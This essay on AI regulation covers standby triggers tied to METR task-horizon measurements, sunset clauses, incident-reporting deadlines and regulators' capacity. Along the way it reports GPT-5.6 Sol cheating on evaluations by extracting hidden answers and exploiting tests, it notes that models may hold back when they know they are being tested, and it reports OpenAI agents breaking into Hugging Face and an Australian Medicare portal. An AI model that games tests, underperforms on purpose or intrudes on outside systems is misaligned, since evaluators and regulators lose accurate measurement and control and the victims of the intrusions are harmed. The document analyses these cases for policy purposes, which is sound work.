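AI developers have also written conditional rules for themselves. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 essay, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes the general form: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and it delays deployment or development if it needs time to add them. These commitments resemble standby rules, but the developer usually chooses the metric, measures the model and decides whether the trigger has been met, and it can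 rewrite the commitment. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Even while a commitment stands, people can disagree about whether the developer has reached the threshold. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to be monitoring its own AI development more closely and to have made its models harder to steal, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR then estimated that the company was improving its AI 1.3 to 3 times as fast as a year earlier, with a central estimate of about 2, right at the threshold.

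In a comment quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR said she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of METR's report and the company's policy. Redactions in the report made this hard for outsiders to settle, and METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A statute could let someone other than Anthropic see the evidence and decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

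Developers sometimes make findings against their own interest. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety framework, the first model the company had released that did. OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards. But nobody outside OpenAI could have required that finding, and a less cautious company could have interpreted the same evidence differently.

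### The conditional start date that the EU dropped

The EU considered a standby rule for the AI Act and decided against it. The Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to make the start conditional. (The full set of amendments appears, marked up against the original law, in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026).)

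Under the proposal, the Commission would first have adopted a decision confirming that adequate standards, specifications or guidelines were available to help companies comply. The duties would have started six months later for stand-alone systems and 12 months later for AI in regulated products. If no decision came in time, they would have started anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The trigger thus depended on a judgment about whether the available supporting material was adequate, and the Commission would have made that judgment while also being responsible for some of the material.

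The legislature kept the two latest dates and removed the condition. A recital in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says the original date had to move because standards and guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and companies faced significantly higher costs. It directs the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time, to "ensure legal certainty" and avoid further delay. The recital does not discuss the abandoned condition, but this wording strongly suggests that the legislature removed it for the sake of legal certainty.

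Under the proposal, a company might have learned its start date only six months ahead. The duties for stand-alone systems could have started before December 2027 only if the Commission had adopted its decision before 2 June 2027. Since the amending law entered into force in late July 2026, the condition could have brought the start forward by at most about ten months, and the delays to the standards made such an early start unlikely. Legislators therefore gave up a small chance of an earlier start in return for a date that companies could plan around.

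That was probably a sensible trade for this trigger, which measured how ready companies were to comply, but it is less relevant to triggers based on danger. If a rule addresses a capability that could appear next spring or in five years, a fixed date would probably be too early or too late.

### A specimen rule with a task-horizon trigger

Suppose a legislature had enacted the following rule in February 2026, using the task horizon as its metric:

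- **Metric:** the model's 50% task horizon on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks.
- **Level:** 40 hours, about one working week.
- **Measurement:** by METR or another evaluator that the government approves.
- **Finding:** automatic when the evaluator publishes its result.
- **Consequence:** within 30 days the developer must give government evaluators access, protect the model's weights to a set standard and monitor internal use.
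- **Switching off:** the duties end if a new measurement of the same model is below 30 hours.

The duties switch off at a lower level than the one that switches them on, so that small changes don't turn them on and off repeatedly. Since measurement takes one to two weeks, a developer would have to comply about six weeks after the evaluator got access to the model. If the task horizon doubles every four months, that is roughly a third of the doubling time.

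OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would have been a hard case for this rule. When METR (2026) evaluated it in June, it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

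METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded them, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

A statute could name METR's standard method, in which case the duties would not apply. But that method counts cheating as failure, so a model can score lower because it cheats more, even though breaking into the test may show the kind of skill that worries a regulator. Counting cheating as success can overstate a model's ability, because a model that finds the answer by cheating has not shown that it can do the work. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

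The measurement behind a trigger can also be revised after it is published, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. METR added the model to its chart on 20 February 2026 with a horizon of about 14.5 hours. The 95% interval ran from six hours to nearly 98, according to Aigazine. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. If the trigger had been set at 12 hours, the model would have switched the rule on in February, then fallen one minute below the trigger 11 days later. Its developer would already have spent money on compliance, and would still have been subject to the duties if the rule switched off only at, say, nine hours.

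The table applies both levels to these readings. It includes another horizon figure for Opus 4.6, which METR calculated without the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available.

| Model and method | 50% task horizon | 12-hour level | 40-hour level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, as first published | about 14.5 hours | Reached | Not reached |
| Claude Opus 4.6, after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes | Not reached | Not reached |
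| Claude Opus 4.6, private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | Not reached | Not reached |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as failure | 11.3 hours | Not reached | Not reached |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating discarded | 71 hours | Reached | Reached |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as success | over 270 hours | Reached | Reached |

The specimen rule has another defect: its 40-hour trigger is beyond the range of its test. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 was longer than 30 hours, so any reading of 40 hours would have been an extrapolation. METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months up to February, already described the suite as nearly saturated.

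A law that named this suite would have needed a new metric by November, when METR published results with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a human about a working week. That is almost exactly the specimen's level, so the developer and the regulator could easily have disputed whether Astra had reached it. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra on 3 September, according to AFP, 11 weeks before METR's update.

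### How much time a measurement error costs

A measurement error makes a trigger fire early or late. If a reading is wrong by a factor of f and the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the error in time is the doubling time multiplied by log₂ f. METR's March note describes the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. At a doubling time of four months, an error of that size makes the trigger fire four months early or late. The correction to Opus 4.6 was equivalent to only about five weeks, while the difference between 11.3 and 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol was equivalent to nearly 11 months.

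An error of four months is tolerable compared with the 39 months that the AI Act took to enter into force, so a noisy trigger can still be much faster than ordinary legislation. The errors matter more to a developer whose model is near the trigger level, because they can determine whether it has costly duties or none. That developer will look for flaws in the measurement, and there are real ones. METR estimates that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Other reasonable ways to fit the curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. One of METR's main authors wrote in its January note that many people overstate the precision of these figures.

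Legislators would also have to choose a standard of proof. If the confidence interval extended a factor of two either side of the central estimate, a law requiring 95% confidence that a model had passed the level would not apply until the central estimate reached twice the level. The duties would start about four months later than under a rule based on the central estimate. If the law instead applied once the upper end of the interval passed the level, the duties would start about four months earlier than under that rule, but they would cover many more models that had not reached the level.

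### False alarms, missed alarms and gaming

An accurate measurement can still cause a false alarm if the metric is poorly correlated with danger. If Naam is right about the gap between benchmarks and real work, a benchmark-based trigger meant to detect automated AI research could fire long before AI can do most of that research. Legislators could use data from real work instead, but the companies own those data, and Naam says Anthropic has not released as much detail as OpenAI.

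The models in METR's November tests were weak at judgment. They did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, for instance, according to Newsroom America. Another way to reduce false alarms, therefore, would be for a rule about automated research to switch on only when a model passes tests of judgment as well as completing long coding tasks. That condition would make little sense in a rule about cyberattacks, because a model might do great damage without good judgment.

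A cyber rule could use a more direct test. The UK government's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Such a test gives a much clearer result than an estimated horizon. But the jump from no successes to almost complete success would have given a regulator little warning, so a rule should include an easier test that activates lighter duties first, much as the circuit breakers have three levels.

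A trigger can fail because nobody measures the model. In August, METR's list of recent models without a time-horizon measurement included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. An automatic rule that depends on a published measurement would not apply to them. The law could treat a large new model as having reached the trigger level until its developer obtains a valid measurement, which would give companies a reason to book an evaluation early. The government would then need to ensure that evaluators had enough staff, or waits for tests would delay releases.

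Developers normally want high test scores, which attract customers. But if a high score triggers costly legal duties, a developer has a reason to supply an early version of the model, withhold useful tools or limit the computation available for each task. The model may also do worse on purpose. METR's progress report notes that models are typically aware of being tested, and that capable ones may moderate their performance. OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

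Evaluators can keep their tasks private, choose the tools themselves and compare the test results with the model's later performance in ordinary use. A law could also punish a company for deliberately lowering a score. These measures would work better against developers who lower scores than against models that hide their abilities without being told to. Evaluators also need independence. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR changed none of its conclusions after the review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A standby rule would have to give the evaluator a right to publish its finding, or at least to send it to the regulator.

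### Several indicators, or a human finding

Using several tests can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose each of three tests has a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real danger, and that their errors are independent. These illustrative numbers show how much the rule for combining the tests matters.

| Condition for activation | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a missed alarm |
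|---|---|---|
| A single test | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of three tests | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| All three | 0.1% | 48.8% |

Requiring two of the three tests is better than relying on one, on both counts. The advantage shrinks if the tests share a weakness, as AI tests often do. For example, a model that deliberately underperforms on one test may well underperform on all three. The tests must also measure the same danger, so a cyber test and a biology test should feed separate triggers, because a model can be dangerous in one field and harmless in the other.

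A human finding can take account of evidence that no formula includes. For example, METR informally concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. Any trigger based on these tests also depends partly on human judgment, because METR's reviewers decide which runs count as cheating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs first scored as successes.

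A rule that takes effect only when an official makes a finding could fail because the official never makes one. The Commission held its power over the compute threshold for 28 months without reaching a decision, and bank authorities have sometimes left their buffers at zero when the guide gave the maximum. But US courts have long accepted laws that depend on an official's finding of fact, and they may be warier of a rule that a private evaluator can switch on.

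Legislators could solve much of this problem by setting separate rules for light and costly duties. Light duties, such as notifying the government and giving its evaluators access, would start automatically if any of the evaluator's published scoring methods put the model above the threshold. Costly duties would start 21 days later unless an official published reasons for rejecting the result.

With a trigger level of 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would have come under the light duties on 20 February, and METR's correction would have arrived ten days before the heavier duties began. With a trigger level of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have come under the light duties in June. Officials would then have had three weeks to examine the model and METR's reasons for thinking it unexceptional, and could reasonably have stopped the heavier duties on that basis. They would have had to defend that decision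 to a public that could see the readings of 71 and 270 hours.

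## Sunset clauses and fixed review dates

A sunset clause ends a law, power or order on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. This can speed up a government's response because legislators may accept a measure sooner if they know it will end, and because the end date makes them decide again on newer facts. But it can also slow the response if legislators miss the date and the rule lapses, leaving a gap, or if renewal becomes routine and nobody looks at the newer facts.

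### What can expire

The effect of a sunset depends on what it ends:

- **A whole law.** Its duties, powers and protections all stop.
- **A delegated power.** Rules already made under the power normally stay in force, but nobody can update them without a new law, so the expiry slows later responses.
- **An emergency order.** The company may resume what the order stopped, unless officials justify a new order.
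- **A bar on state laws.** States regain the power to legislate, so the expiry may lead to more rules.

A review clause, by contrast, requires someone to examine a law and report on it by a set date, but the law stays in force whatever the report concludes. California's SB 53, for example, requires a yearly assessment of its definitions.

A sunset clause can depend on a condition instead of a date. Gangur (2025), in *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses*, distinguishes ordinary sunsets from conditional ones, which are less predictable. For example, a law could end once AI models passed a certain safety test. Such a law would share the main weakness of a standby rule, which is that somebody would have to establish that the condition had been met.

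### Why a temporary law may pass sooner

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen made the most detailed case for sunsets in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). He starts from the fact that a temporary law formally differs from a permanent one only in that it ends unless the legislature extends it. This difference matters a great deal because passing any law takes a lot of effort.

Gersen argues that passing a temporary law the first time almost certainly takes less effort than passing an equivalent permanent one. The legislature then has to spend more effort to renew it. If we ignore the effort of defending the law in between, the total effort for a temporary law renewed once is E + δ^k × R, where E is the effort of passing it, R is the effort of renewing it after k years, and δ is how much effort one year away counts compared with the same effort today.

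Suppose passing a permanent law takes 10 units of effort, passing a temporary one takes 6 each time, and δ is 0.9. A three-year law then takes 6 + 0.729 × 6, or about 10.4 units, while a five-year law takes about 9.5. Gersen concludes that laws with very short terms probably take more effort overall, but that neither temporary nor permanent laws always take less. For response time, the effort needed for the first vote matters most, and it is lower for the temporary law.

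The size of this advantage is unknown. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with about half of its powers set to expire at the end of 2005. The sunset may have helped, but Congress was under such pressure to act that it might have passed a permanent law almost as quickly.

### Deciding again on newer facts

Gersen's second argument is that a legislature facing an uncertain problem will make better decisions if it has to decide more than once, because it has more evidence the second time. Public alarm after a shocking event may also have faded by then, so a sunset lets the legislature act without making an overreaction permanent. Companies that know more than legislators also have a reason to be honest, because legislators can punish misleading claims at the next renewal. This reasoning applies to AI, where developers hold much of the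 evidence and forecasts of the danger differ widely.

Ranchordás (2015), in *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*, treats a temporary rule as a test. An experimental regulation applies on a small scale for a limited time, and officials then evaluate it. This lets regulators respond to a new product in a "prompt but adaptable" way before they fully understand it. She contrasts this with a "sunrise clause", which delays a rule until a future date or until a condition is met, much like a standby rule.

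Sofia Ranchordás developed these ideas mainly for services such as Uber and Airbnb, which a city can regulate differently from its neighbours. Such local experiments are harder with a frontier AI model, because the same model is available everywhere and one escape could affect people far outside the test area. Regulators could more easily experiment with procedures, such as by requiring a few developers to try a new form of safety audit for a year.

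Temporary rules make planning harder, and critics often object that they undermine legal certainty. Ranchordás (2015) argues in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society, and that this gives people more certainty in the long run. This argument is more convincing for a rule about how to write a report than for one that requires a company to build a more secure data centre.

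Gersen acknowledges that companies may do as little as possible to comply if a temporary law requires expensive changes and they expect it to lapse. The law will then seem ineffective, which may lead the legislature to drop it. He therefore expects sunsets to be more useful when the new information comes from outside research than when it comes from watching how companies respond. Much of the evidence on AI capabilities would arrive whether or not a law was temporary, which makes AI a better case for sunsets than many other industries.

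Kysar (2011) disputes the whole argument, saying that sunsets do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Deciding who is right requires evidence about what legislatures do when a law comes up for renewal.

### What happens at renewal

The evidence is mixed and consists mostly of individual cases. Gersen found no comprehensive study of how temporary and permanent laws compare, but he gives examples of nearly every outcome. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. It let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992 and a ban on certain assault weapons expire in 2004. In 1986 it renewed the law on cleaning up toxic waste sites with extensive changes. In March 2006 it renewed most of the expiring PATRIOT Act powers, after extending them for three months to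 finish an intense debate.

Starting in 1976, about half of American states passed sunset laws, which would close agencies or end regulations unless a review justified keeping them. The reviews took a lot of work, and the states soon lost interest. A critic whom Gersen quotes thought the laws had abolished only trivial regulations, which the states would probably have repealed anyway.

These cases show that renewal is not always automatic, but they do not show how often it is. They also suggest that better evidence is only one influence on the decision. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* offers a model in which renewal depends on the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary one lapsed, and on whether certain key legislators find that acceptable, rather than on the temporary policy itself. If the lapse of a temporary AI safety law would leave no rules, a key legislator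 who was content with that could demand major concessions for renewing the law, even if it had worked well.

### A cybersecurity law with four expiry dates

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shows how a sunset clause can fail in both ways described above. The act encourages companies to share information about cyber threats with the US government and each other. Among other things, it protects them from antitrust liability for doing so and exempts the shared information from public-records laws. Congress set the act to expire after about ten years, on 30 September 2025.

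The act lapsed on that date, just before a government shutdown. On 12 November Congress extended it to 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). It lapsed again for four days until President Trump signed an extension to 30 September, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). Congress met the third deadline with a stopgap budget law that moved the expiry to 11 December 2026. The act has had four expiry dates in less than 15 months.

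Most members of Congress did not want the act to end. The Senate passed the stopgap 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48, according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*, although those votes were about funding the whole government. A long extension also has bipartisan support. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee. He wants the renewal to ban the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. If the act had been permanent, Paul could have blocked amendments to it, but it would have stayed in force.

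The gaps seem to have done limited damage to existing arrangements. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organisations from starting to share or sharing more. This is one practitioner's impression, and it is hard to count the companies that decided not to share.

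Congress also made the February extension retroactive to September 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). This protects companies that kept sharing information during the gap, but a company deciding whether to share in October 2025 could not have known that it would be protected.

A lapse could do more harm now. The US Treasury has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, where companies and agencies work together to find and fix software flaws quickly as AI makes attacks easier. Industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) warned that the project depends on the act's protections.

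The expiry dates have not yet led Congress to update the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The extensions of November 2025 and February 2026 changed only the end date. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act does not specifically address AI or explicitly cover industrial control systems. Daniel wants new definitions for threats such as distillation attacks, which copy a model's abilities.

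The deadlines encouraged members of Congress to write new versions of the act. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. In November, 35 business associations were still urging Congress to keep that provision in the final law, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

Many sunsets fall on the same day, which is part of the problem. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists government funding, transport programmes, parts of farm policy and several health programmes among the matters that Congress must settle or extend by 11 December. Legislators with that many deadlines have a strong incentive to extend laws without revising them. They would probably do the same with an AI law that expired at the end of a budget period.

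### The AI Act's five-year delegation

The European Commission's power to change the compute threshold also has an end date, but it is very unlikely to lapse by accident. Article 97 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, grants the power for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on it at least nine months before the term ends, by about the end of October 2028. The power then renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the term ends, by about the end of April 2029.

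This "tacit" extension reverses the usual effect of a sunset, because the power continues if the legislature does nothing. It avoids a gap like the ones in the American cybersecurity law. This makes sense for a power to update rules, since its expiry would leave the threshold at 10^25 FLOP until the legislature passed a new law. But tacit extension also removes most of the pressure to decide anything. Parliament and the Council can already revoke the power at any time, so the end of the term gives them little new authority.

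Kouroutakis (2020), in *The Virtues of Sunset Clauses*, compares a sunset clause to an "alarm clock" for an institution that holds an exclusive power and does not use it, because the approaching expiry gives the institution a reason to act. The Commission had held its power over the threshold for about 28 months without changing it, so a sunset clause might have helped. Under Article 97, however, the Commission could keep the power for another five years after reporting that it had never used it.

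Article 112 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, separately requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. The Commission must also evaluate parts of the Act by 2 August 2028 and the whole Act by 2 August 2029, and repeat both evaluations every four years. If necessary, it must propose amendments, taking account of developments in technology.

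The yearly review does not cover the compute threshold, which is one of the numbers in the Act most likely to go out of date. The evaluation of the whole Act is due about three months after the last date for opposing the extension of the Commission's powers. Parliament and the Council might therefore have to decide whether to oppose the extension before seeing the most complete evidence of how the Act is working. The Commission could avoid this timing problem by publishing its evaluation early.

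### A three-year bar on state AI laws

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Tech Times, a technology news site, reports that the draft would stop states from making new laws on how developers build and train AI models. The ban would expire after three years. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce their laws on matters such as civil rights and privacy.

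The short term was partly a response to earlier defeats. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt at a federal bar also failed. The 2026 draft attracted sponsors from both parties, so a shorter and narrower bar may have been easier to accept. It still met strong opposition from trade unions, consumer groups and a group of House Democrats working on AI policy. A sunset does little to satisfy people who think the rules will matter most in the next three years. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the draft a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from addressing new harms.

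The bar could slow the response to a new danger by more than three years. Suppose a problem with training methods appeared just after the bar began, and federal law did not cover it. If a state could start legislating only when the bar ended, and then needed a year to pass a law and bring it into force, the delay would be four years. In that time, the task horizon would double 12 times if it doubled every four months, or about seven times if it doubled every seven months. The delay would be much shorter if Congress acted first. The draft would also try to make up for the bar by placing federal duties on the largest developers, including audits twice a year.

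The sunset would give Congress a deadline for deciding whether those federal rules were good enough to replace state laws for longer. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that would oversee the auditors, but only for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. If Congress had passed the draft promptly, it would have had to decide on the sunset and the funding at around the same time. But Congress might extend the bar on state laws a few months at a time, as it did with the cybersecurity act. States would then remain unable to act while the federal rules stayed unchanged.

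### Emergency declarations after COVID-19

The time limits that states placed on governors after the pandemic address a different danger, that an emergency measure will continue after the reason for it has gone. Kouroutakis and Ranchordas argue in *Snoozing Democracy* that temporary suspensions of ordinary law often outlast the crises that led to them, even when the suspensions have sunset clauses.

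A 1976 Michigan law limited emergency declarations to 28 days unless the legislature extended them. When the legislature refused an extension in spring 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer continued the emergency under a 1945 law that had no such limit, until the state's Supreme Court struck down the 1945 law that October. Officials could get around an expiry date in an AI emergency statute in the same way if they could switch to export controls, which have no fixed end.

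Pennsylvania's voters closed a similar gap in 2021. Before then, an emergency declaration lasted up to 90 days and the governor could keep renewing it. The constitution now requires the legislature's approval to extend a declaration beyond 21 days or to issue a new one based on substantially the same facts. Kentucky, Ohio and other states also adopted limits, according to the Cato Institute.

Voting every few weeks helps only if legislators get new information before each vote. According to the Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny*, reviews are central to whether sunset clauses in emergency laws work. For an AI emergency, the law could require the governor to publish the latest test results a few days before each vote, along with an explanation of what had changed since the declaration.

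### How long a term should be

The table shows how many times the task horizon would double during different terms if its growth stayed steady.

| Length of term | Example | Doublings at four months each | Doublings at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Proposed limit on AI emergency orders | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Three years | Draft bar on state laws | 9 | 5.1 |
| Five years | Delegated powers in the AI Act | 15 | 8.6 |

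In 30 days the horizon would grow by only 10% to 19%, so a decision to renew that soon will usually depend on what investigators have learned about the particular model rather than on general progress in AI. METR's standard tests take one to two weeks, so 30 days allows at least one round of testing and some time to consider the results.

If models could complete tasks of eight working hours when a law took effect, three years at the faster rate would bring nine doublings, to tasks of about 4,100 hours, or roughly two years of human work. At the slower rate they would reach about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. After five years, the horizon would have grown about 380-fold at the slower rate and almost 33,000-fold at the faster one, and these estimates are too far apart to plan around. Legislators therefore cannot be confident that a number they choose today will still make sense at the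 end of either term.

Much shorter terms for whole laws would not solve this. The narrow 2026 amendment to the AI Act took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, which was unusually quick. If a law lasted only a year and renewing it also took eight months, the legislature would have to start four months after the law took effect, with little experience of how it worked. Companies would also have little reason to invest in complying.

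A term of three to five years is therefore reasonable for a whole law, if somebody can update its details in the meantime. A yearly review could do this if it ended in a decision. For example, the Commission could have to propose a new compute threshold each year or publish its reasons for keeping the old one. At four months per doubling, a yearly decision would still come only once every three doublings, but that is far better than once every 15, as with a five-year review.

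Legislators should also decide what happens if they miss the deadline. An emergency order or a bar on state laws should expire, because each prevents somebody from acting and its supporters should have to justify continuing it. Safety duties and the power to update them should normally continue, since an unrelated dispute could otherwise cause a lapse that leaves the public unprotected, as nearly happened on a larger scale with the cybersecurity act.

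## Staff, access and procedures prepared in advance

Officials need staff who can run tests if they have to justify an emergency order again after 30 days, or publish new test results before a legislature votes to extend it. The other mechanisms also depend on such staff. A law may let a minister act within an hour, but if nobody in the ministry can tell whether a warning is sound, the minister has to wait to find out or act without knowing.

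US officials had some capacity to evaluate Fable 5 in June 2026 but made little use of it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. No one in the federal government is legally required to listen to CAISI, and its findings apparently had little effect on the decision, which senior officials, business leaders and a former White House adviser tried to influence.

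### What a government needs to have ready

Public capacity has at least six parts, and most of them take longer to build than an emergency lasts:

- Expert staff can judge a company's claims about its model. They are hard to hire because they can easily earn more in the private sector, as Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.
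- Standing access lets them examine a model without first negotiating a contract, including models that the company has not released.
- Validated tests show whether a model has a particular dangerous ability. The UK's AI Security Institute needed five months to build its hardest simulated company network.
- Incident reports tell officials what has already gone wrong, including inside companies.
- Draft orders save time on legal writing. Commerce could restrict Fable 5 within a day partly because it had often sent similar letters to chip companies.
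- Rehearsed procedures settle who receives a warning at night, who checks it, who signs an order and who tells the hospitals that use the model.

A gap in one part of the preparation can make the other parts useless. In June, for example, the Commerce Department had a familiar form of letter but no tested way to limit the order's effect to foreign users.

### Two intrusions and the delay in noticing them

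OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to its August technical report, OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. It announced this the next day.

The Australian authorities took much longer to learn of an intrusion. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government found out on 10 September, 84 days later. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes the target as a health statistics website and says the model had bypassed safeguards during training. If the task horizon doubles every four months, 84 days is about 70% of the doubling time.

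Several laws set deadlines for reporting such events. California's SB 53 created a channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Governor of California, 2025). Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027. The experts who advised Governor Newsom in November recommended cutting California's 15-day deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation.

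Under both laws, the deadline starts running only when the developer knows about the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. The table applies each deadline to the two cases. For Australia, it assumes the best case, that OpenAI noticed the intrusion on the day it happened. The deadline would have made no difference if OpenAI noticed the incident on or after the date in the last column.

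| Deadline | Hugging Face: report due, counting from 20 July | Australia, best case: report due | Australia, best case: days saved | Australia: no effect if OpenAI noticed on or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 4 August | 3 July | 69 | 26 August |
| 72 hours | 23 July | 21 June | 81 | 7 September |
| 48 hours | 22 July | 20 June | 82 | 8 September |
| 24 hours | 21 July | 19 June | 83 | 9 September |

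The deadlines would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI announced its finding within about a day. Earlier detection would have helped more. If OpenAI had noticed on 11 July and reported within 24 hours, officials would have known by 12 July, while the attack was still under way.

In the Australian case, the time a deadline would have saved depends almost entirely on when OpenAI noticed the intrusion. If it noticed immediately, a 15-day deadline would have saved ten weeks, and a 24-hour deadline only two weeks more. If it noticed on 9 September, no deadline in the table would have saved any time. Cutting California's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours can save at most 13 days per incident, while detecting an intrusion as it happens could save months.

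Lawmakers could improve detection directly by requiring developers to record what their agents do on outside networks and to check those records at fixed intervals. Victims can also help with detection. If an official had asked every large developer on 16 July to search its records for contact with Hugging Face, OpenAI might have found its agents a few days sooner.

The British government is considering how to get serious incidents and near misses reported. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, points out that a reporting duty might apply only to victims, such as operators of essential services. Such a duty would be useful when the victim is the first to notice an intrusion, as Hugging Face was, but would not help if the victim missed it, as seems to have happened in Australia.

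A deadline also helps only if the law covers the incident and the report reaches the right government. In his September executive order, Newsom asked experts whether to widen California's definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control events like the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Length News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). This suggests the existing definition may not clearly cover them. A report filed in Sacramento would have reached the Australian government only if a Californian official had passed it on.

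### Strong legal access and few evaluators in Brussels

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of the three bodies compared here, but only a small team to use them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures two days later: 145 staff in the whole AI Office, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

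Epoch AI had identified at least 33 models above the Act's compute threshold by mid-2025, so the evaluation unit had about one person per model. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. She also warned the office not to neglect biological and loss-of-control risks just because no visible accident had happened yet.

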